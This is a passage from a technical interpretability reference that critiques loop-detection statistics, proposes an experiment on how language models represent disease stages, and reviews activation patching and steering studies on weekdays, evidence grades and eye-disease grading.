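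For nine stages on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at a threshold of 0.68, the distance between neighboring stages. It lasts until 1.73, when stages 1, 4 and 7 link into a triangle across the middle. The flat 270-degree arc also produces a loop, but it appears later, at 1.41, when the two ends link, and lasts only until 1.85. If the distance between stages grows steadily with their separation in the order, as it does for a horseshoe in the full space, no loop appears.

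David and Fomin ran this test on the nouns. When the prompt imposed a cycle, the longest-lived loop in Gemma 31B lasted 11.5 times as long as in random points of the same number and dimension. When the prompt arranged the nouns in a family tree, the ratio was 2.0 in Gemma and 4.7 in Qwen 27B. The test therefore distinguished a cycle from a tree, though less clearly in Qwen. They don't report the result for an imposed line, which would have been a more useful comparison here. They treat the method as a secondary check because seven to twelve points are very few for it.

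Ignoring the order of the stages can also mislead researchers. Suppose a path returns to health at stage 7 and then moves away again, as Llama's path for Parkinson's seems to. Persistent homology could find a long-lived loop through stages 1 to 7, with stages 8 and 9 forming a tail. The activations would contain a real loop, but death would not be next to health. Researchers therefore need to check which stages a loop passes through, and in what order.

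### Why shuffled labels are the wrong comparison

All these scores need a null model, which shows what the same analysis produces when there is no loop. The usual choice is to shuffle the labels and run the analysis again. David and Fomin did this 2,000 times for each scrambled order. With seven values, 14 of the 5,040 possible orders describe the same ring, differing only in starting point or direction. A shuffle therefore has about a one in 360 chance of matching the ring, which limits how low the test's p-value can go. With nine stages, that chance would be about one in 20,000.

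Comparing the data with shuffled labels can't distinguish a straight line, a horseshoe and a loop. Shuffling makes the order meaningless, and all three shapes have a meaningful order, so all three easily pass the test. A very small $p$-value shows only that neighbouring values are more alike than distant ones.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, which studies the shapes of numbers during arithmetic, has some of the most careful permutation thresholds in the field. It keeps a direction only if the centroids vary along it more than they do in 99 per cent of 1,000 shuffles. One of its steps then reports a circle if all of the following hold:

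- The strongest frequency is shared by the two leading coordinates, and in two coordinates it holds at least 30 per cent of the total power.
- Both coordinates beat shuffled orders at the 1 per cent level, after allowing for the search over frequencies.
- The second component has at least 0.3 times the variance of the first, which excludes a straight line.

A horseshoe can meet all these conditions for a circle. In the disease that adds one symptom per stage, PC2 has 0.26 times the variance of PC1, so the horseshoe narrowly fails the last condition. When similarity halves with each step, that ratio is 0.71. A single wave across the nine stages then holds about 47 per cent of the power in the first two components, and both components should beat the shuffled orders. The stages would therefore count as a circle, even though their order is open and distance from the first stage grows at every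 step.

The paper bases its verdict on a later step, which compares each named shape with a cubic polynomial in the value, a smooth curve with two ends. It selects a shape only if the data are at least about 150 times as probable under that shape as under the cubic, with a stricter threshold for concepts with six or fewer values. This is much closer to the right test, and a cubic can follow a simple horseshoe fairly well.

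Comparing a circle with a cubic doesn't test whether the path closes, for two reasons. First, some candidate circles have two or three times the period that the earlier step found. If that period was nine stages, a circle with a period of eighteen would place the nine stages on an arc of only 160 degrees. Second, the evidence adds up over thousands of arithmetic problems, so a slight misfit counts thousands of times. In the best-supported comparisons, the median gap in log evidence was 10,866, compared with a threshold of 5. A gap that large rules out a cubic path, but a rippled open curve like the one for character counts could presumably beat the cubic too.

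### Random walks and smooth open curves

For a PCA plot, a random walk is a better null than shuffled labels because it also produces a horseshoe. In the full space, it is too weak a null because it almost never returns to its start. Any return would then count as significant, even one caused by a few shared words.

The most useful null for a loop is a smooth open curve that matches the data except that it never turns back. Researchers could build one from the measured distances by averaging the squared distances over all pairs one step apart, then two steps apart, and so on. If the averages fall at long separations, researchers would adjust them as little as possible so that they never decrease as separation grows. They would then find points that match the adjusted distances as closely as possible, add as much scatter as real paraphrases show, and compute the closure and return ratios.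 Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ratios that an open order with this much curvature and noise would produce.

If the real ratios fall well outside that range, the return is larger than a horseshoe or random scatter would produce. A 270-degree arc would also fall outside the range, so whether the shape is a loop depends on the closure ratio. Finding out why the stages return requires changing the sentences themselves, because no null model built from the activations can reveal the cause.

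### A design for disease stages

The following design is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has run it. It is meant to separate four explanations of a return: the model's knowledge of disease, the wording of the sentences, the bend of a horseshoe, and chance.

Each stage would have forty sentences, made by combining eight sentence frames with five descriptions of the patient's condition. A frame might be "Since last spring, Maria has been ___, her sister told us." All sentences in a frame would have the same opening and the same last token, and the descriptions would have about the same number of tokens. This addresses the most obvious problem with the original sentences, whose opening words change from stage to stage. Two people would write the descriptions separately, and doctors who hadn't seen the intended order would sort them by severity. Subtracting each frame's average would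 remove what the frame contributes by itself.

The descriptions of health and death, "has been feeling completely well" and "has been dead", are unusual however well they fit the frame, so the analysis would run once with all nine stages and again with only stages 2 to 8. If the nine stages lie on a circle, the remaining seven cover 240 degrees, and stage 8 should still be slightly closer to stage 2 than stages 6 and 7 are. If the curve returns toward its start only because of the two end stages, that return would disappear in the second run.

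Two non-medical series would use the same frames, with small changes to the subject. One would describe a house decaying from sound to collapsed, which is an open order with the same overall direction as a disease. The other would follow a garden through a year, which is cyclic. A method that finds a loop in the house series or misses the one in the garden series isn't ready to be used on diseases. A bout of flu would be a useful medical counterpart to the garden, since most patients end up healthy again.

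The study would cover eight progressive diseases. Researchers would choose the layers, the distance measure and the thresholds using four of them, then test those choices once on the other four. With nine stages per disease and forty sentences per stage, the model would process 2,880 sentences, which takes very little compute. No prompt in the main analysis would mention stages, severity or cycles. In a second run, researchers could ask the model how severe the condition is, to see whether the task changes the shape.

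| What the stages do | All nine stages | The decaying house | The four test diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a nearly straight line | Closure ratio near 8, return ratio 1 | Either result is possible | Ends far apart in each |
| Form a horseshoe | Closure ratio between about 1.4 and 3, return ratio 1, within the range of the open null | Probably a horseshoe too | The same bend, with no return in the full space |
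| Form a loop | Closure ratio near 1, return ratio near 0.35 | No loop | Health next to death in each |
| Return because of wording | Depends on the descriptions; changes when another person writes them | Similar returns where the same words recur | A different stage comes back in each |
| Have no clear order | Both ratios near 1, weak match with either template | Possibly a clear order | Nearest stages differ from disease to disease |

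The shape could also differ between diseases. A model might represent Alzheimer's as an open curve and a disease with long remissions as something closer to a loop, and averaging over diseases would hide both shapes. The 36 distances should therefore be reported separately for each disease, along with their spread across paraphrases.

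## Does the model use the shape when it answers?

A model's activations can hold information that never affects its answers. Probes and plots can't show whether a model uses the information, so researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes. Such experiments have shown that models use the positions of weekdays and months on their circles. There seems to be no comparable experiment on disease stages, and the closest medical studies don't establish whether models use the order that a probe can read.

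### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies an activation, or part of one, from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model completing "The Eiffel Tower is in". Researchers save an activation from that run, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the original. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the model was using that activation to locate the landmark.

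Researchers can also patch a single direction $v$ of length 1. Patching from run A into run B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

which changes the activation's position along $v$ and leaves everything else alone.

Steering adds a vector to the activation, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and needs no second run. The vector is often the difference between two centroids, so increasing $\alpha$ moves the activation in a straight line from one value towards the other.

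### Moving a day around its circle

To test whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles, Engels and colleagues reused problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle. Moving it to Thursday's place, for example, should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts so no other trace of Monday remained. They tried every alternative day or month in every problem, which made 294 patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

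In the early layers, moving the point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. It usually worked better than swapping the first five principal components, but that comparison is a little unfair, because the swap left traces of the original day in the other components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

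The researchers measured success by subtracting the old answer's logit (the score a model gives to a possible next token) from the new answer's. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference for weekdays was 2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. The probe that located this circle had been trained to find one, so Engels and colleagues repeated the test in the plane that their sparse autoencoder had found, where the difference was 2.01, or about 7 to 1. When they reused the plane and the circle at layer 6, the plane still worked (2.32) but the circle had no effect. The plane is therefore unlikely to be a product of the probe.

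They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. This result fits the view that the model treats the circle as continuous, but it also fits the view of Gupta and colleagues that the days are seven separate states. If a model picked the nearest of seven stored days, each day would cover an equal slice of the plane, and the answer would again depend on the angle.

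A model can also have a curve that it doesn't use. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hanna and colleagues, which found a U-shape in the representation of the numbers from 0 to 100 but concluded that the shape was not causal. The same could be true of a horseshoe for disease stages.

### Along the curve or straight across

Wurgaft and colleagues compared two ways of shifting an activation in Llama 3.1 8B from one value to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. For each pair of values, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a straight line between the two centroids, and then with each of 50 points along a smooth curve through all the centroids. They averaged the model's output probabilities over 16 prompts.

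Steering along the curve shifted probability steadily from each value to the next. Steering along the straight line instead made the probability jump, as already described for weekdays, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated tokens than to any single value. The probability also jumped for months, letters and ages. Letters and ages have two ends, so the representation of such an order can also curve enough to affect steering.

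The answers change in order along the curve partly because of how the curve is constructed. A curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the centroids for Wednesday and Thursday, where we would expect the model to answer "Wednesday" and "Thursday". The reverse experiment is better evidence that the model uses the shape. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and the path they found followed the bend of the original curve.

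Both experiments examine how the model represents the answer more than how it represents the question. The researchers grouped the activations by the correct answer and took them from layer 28 of 32, where the model may already be preparing its output. The activations' shape could therefore come partly from the shape of the output probabilities.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering along a straight line. The researchers steered the activations from a bell-shaped prediction over numbers centred on 300 towards one centred on 700. Along the straight line, the prediction had become much too wide by the time its centre reached 500. When they followed the curve instead, the prediction kept roughly its original width as its centre moved.

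### Damaging the subspace

Tiblias and colleagues tested whether a model needs the subspace in which dates take their shape. They added random noise at the last token of the time expression, in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. They used three tasks the model did well, involving dates, seasons and times of day.

Accuracy fell as the noise grew, even with noise in only two dimensions. Noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had at least 100 dimensions. The noise had less effect in later layers, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens.

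This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on the information in the subspace, but little evidence about whether they depend on its shape. In the first layer, the activation at "January" still mostly represents the word itself, so noise there obscures which month the text mentions. That would make the answers less accurate whether the months lay on a circle, on a line or in no order.

A random subspace is also a weak control. Llama 3.2 3B's activations have 3,072 dimensions, so a random two-dimensional subspace would on average capture less than 0.1% of the squared length of any given direction. A stronger test would add the same amount of noise to a subspace where the activations vary just as much but encode something else, such as the person's name.

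Tiblias and colleagues also report that clearer shapes went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.51. This held only for the three models that did better than chance. The correlation is weaker evidence than the noise test, because an easy task could produce both a clear shape and good answers.

Bassi and Tomar used patching but measured its effect on a probe, not on the model's answers. For a concept such as bracket depth or table column, they took the three directions that best separated the centroids of its values. They then swapped a token's position along those directions with that of a token with a different value. For table columns, this lowered the probe's accuracy by 65 to 83 percentage points, while swapping along three random directions lowered it by less than 1 point.

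Bassi and Tomar report that the ratio between the two falls exceeded 28 for every task and model, but their figures for orders of magnitude in Qwen3 4B give a ratio of about 7. There, $R^2$ fell by 22.2 with the chosen directions and by 3.10 with random ones. A large fall is close to inevitable when the chosen directions are swapped, because they separate the values and the probe uses them to read a value. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the model's own output depends on these directions.

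### Evidence grades that models can't state

A model may also fail to state information that a probe can find in its activations. Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grades of medical evidence and compared their answers with those of the linear probes. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave no usable answers, either because they ignored the format or because they nearly always chose the same grade.

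| Method | Median accuracy | Median rank correlation with the true grade |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 47.1% | 0.342 |
| Model's answer, no examples | 22.2% | −0.034 |
| Model's answer, eight examples | 21.8% | 0.075 |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The study concludes that the models carry an ordered signal about evidence but do not express it.

A simpler explanation is that the probe was trained on this grading scheme and the model has hardly seen it, which may account for most of the gap. About 96 per cent of the graded claims come from a database of clinical trials, and their grades depend on how each trial ranks within that database for risk of bias. The top band is graded moderate, the middle low and the bottom very low. A model given a one-sentence claim cannot know this rule. The probe learned from more than 14,000 labelled claims, and it also relied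 largely on vocabulary.

Tayebi Arasteh then tried steering six models by adding the direction that best predicted the grade to their activations, and measured how certain their answers became. The direction had a larger effect than random directions in only three of the six models, and the average difference was not significant ($p = 0.393$).

This is only weak evidence that the models don't use the grade, because certainty of tone isn't the same as a grade. The direction also came from ridge regression, which finds directions that predict the grade, whether or not they change the output. For its analysis of truth, the same study used the difference between two centroids, noting that earlier work had found that such directions influence behaviour the most. That method would have been a better choice for steering too.

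### Eye disease and the wrong digit

*Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* reports a similar gap for models that grade images by producing a digit. Across four models and four datasets, linear probes were 16 to 77 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. The next table gives accuracy on the photographs of diabetic retinopathy, where always answering "no disease" would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

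| Model | Plain prompt | With steering | With realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 15.6% | 70.2% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.8% | 72.2% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-4 | 13.7% | 74.4% | 92.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 14.8% | 20.5% | 92.4% |

With the plain prompt, Gemma-4 must have misgraded at least four in five of the healthy eyes. A model could score this badly and still rank the eyes fairly well, for example if it graded every eye one step too high.

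The steering results suggest that something like this happened. The method adds a vector based on the difference between classes, with a strength chosen on separate photographs. Every photograph gets the same vector, so the vector can't supply information about any particular eye. Yet in three models the average error fell to between 0.31 and 0.36 of a grade, whereas always answering "no disease" would give an error of about 0.53. So some information about severity was probably already reaching the output, and steering corrected a shared bias. Across all the datasets, steering raised accuracy in 14 of 16 cases. Both exceptions were Qwen models rating the attractiveness of photographs.

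Realignment worked much better, but it says less about what the model uses. It trains small readouts on several layers and combines them into a probability $P_c$ for each grade $c$. It then changes the model's logit $L_c$ for the matching digit:

$$L_c' = L_c - \lambda\,\omega\,(Q_c - P_c)$$

Here $Q_c$ is the model's own probability for that digit, $\omega$ is the confidence of the trained readout, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. When $\lambda$ is large, the trained readout mostly decides the answer. The 92 per cent therefore mainly measures what a trained readout can extract from the activations. Realignment also used a more detailed prompt than the baseline, which may explain part of the gain.

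The paper traces the gap to the last step of the model, which turns an activation into a score for each token. Only about 1 per cent of the squared length of the probe's direction lies in the subspace that directly affects the digits. The five digits span only five of a few thousand dimensions, though, so a random direction would have even less there, about 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the later layers, which could turn severity into a digit indirectly.

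### Can patching create the effect it measures?

Patching can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

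Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output changes from 1 to 5. The information came from the first unit and reached the output through the second, which is normally unused. The result makes it seem that the patched direction is where the network stores its input, although the patch left the third unit unchanged.

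The same thing happened when GPT-2 Small completed sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to Mary. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer to capture which name came first. Patching that direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the entire layer slightly increased it. Without the part of the direction that can't affect the output, patching removed only 13.5 per cent.

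A direction trained in the residual stream did much better. It reversed the preference, with a score of 140.7 per cent, and still scored 127.5 per cent after the same correction.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the distinction between used and unused directions is not arbitrary in a large model, because a rotation that made the misleading direction look like the real one would have to mix activations from separate components. They concede that the distinction is arbitrary in their tiny network, where rotating the hidden units would have that effect.

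Another reply is that the MLP layer might really contain two signals that normally cancel out. The paper argues that this is unlikely, since it would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model.

Their objection applies only weakly to the weekday experiments. Engels and colleagues patched the residual stream, where such illusions are less likely, and stayed within the five directions along which the activations vary most. An unused direction like the one in the example hardly varies, so it would mostly fall outside those five. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation, so the patch had no unpatched part to combine with. However, points between two centroids may still be unlike any activation the model normally produces.

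Bassi and Tomar cite the objection and offer their random directions as a safeguard. But random directions wouldn't reveal the illusion. It arises when researchers train a direction to change the output, and a random direction would rarely contain the right combination.

### A test for disease stages

None of these experiments changed a model's representation of disease stages. Marinescu and colleagues list no patching experiments for disease progression. It is therefore unknown whether the return towards health affects a model's answers.

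Researchers could test whether a model uses the shape, without access to the activations, by asking it to rate a patient from 1 (healthy) to 9 (dead) and looking at the probability of each digit. Wurgaft and colleagues found that when a model answers a question about weekdays, most of the probability goes to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours. If the model treats stage 7 of Parkinson's as close to health, some of the remaining probability should go to 1 or 2. If it all goes to 6 and 8, the shape's return towards health probably has little effect on this kind of answer.

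A fuller experiment could use the forty sentences per stage proposed in the previous section, each followed by the same request for a rating. Researchers would take a sentence about stage 2 and move the activation at its last token towards stage 8, once along a straight line between the two stages' centroids and once along a smooth curve through the centroids of the stages between them. At each point, they would add to the original activation only the difference between that point and the stage 2 centroid, so that the activation keeps its other details about the patient.

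The model's rating might be based on earlier words, such as "unable to walk", instead of the changed activation. Researchers would therefore have to stop the later tokens from attending to those words. Before making this change, they should also replace the whole activation to confirm that the rating depends on it.

The straight path is more informative. The table shows which ratings to expect on each path if the model reads severity along a single direction, and which to expect if it picks the nearest stage.

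| Arrangement of the stages | How the model reads severity | Ratings on the straight path | Ratings on the curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Either way | Rise from 2 to 8 | The same path |
| Each stage adds one symptom | Along one direction | Rise from 2 to 8 | Rise from 2 to 8 |
| Each stage adds one symptom | From the nearest stage | Jump from 2 to 8 halfway | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
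| Flat 270-degree arc | Along one direction | Rise from 2 to 8 | Rise from 2 to 8 |
| Flat 270-degree arc | From the nearest stage | 2, 1, 9, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

If the ratings rise steadily along the straight path, the bend doesn't matter for this answer. If they jump, the model depends on where the stages lie, and the order of the jumps helps to identify the shape. Researchers would need to look at the probability of every digit, because an average could hide a jump. Halfway across the 270-degree arc, a model might give equal probability to 1 and 9, which averages to 5, the same rating a steady rise would produce there.

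The curved path needs a control because it passes through the centroids of stages 3 to 7, where it would produce orderly ratings almost automatically. Researchers could fit the curve without stages 4 and 6, then check whether the model still gives ratings of 4 and 6 at the points where those stages should be. They could also try a curve that bends just as far in a random direction. If that curve produced the same ratings, the result would not be evidence that the model uses the shape formed by the disease stages.
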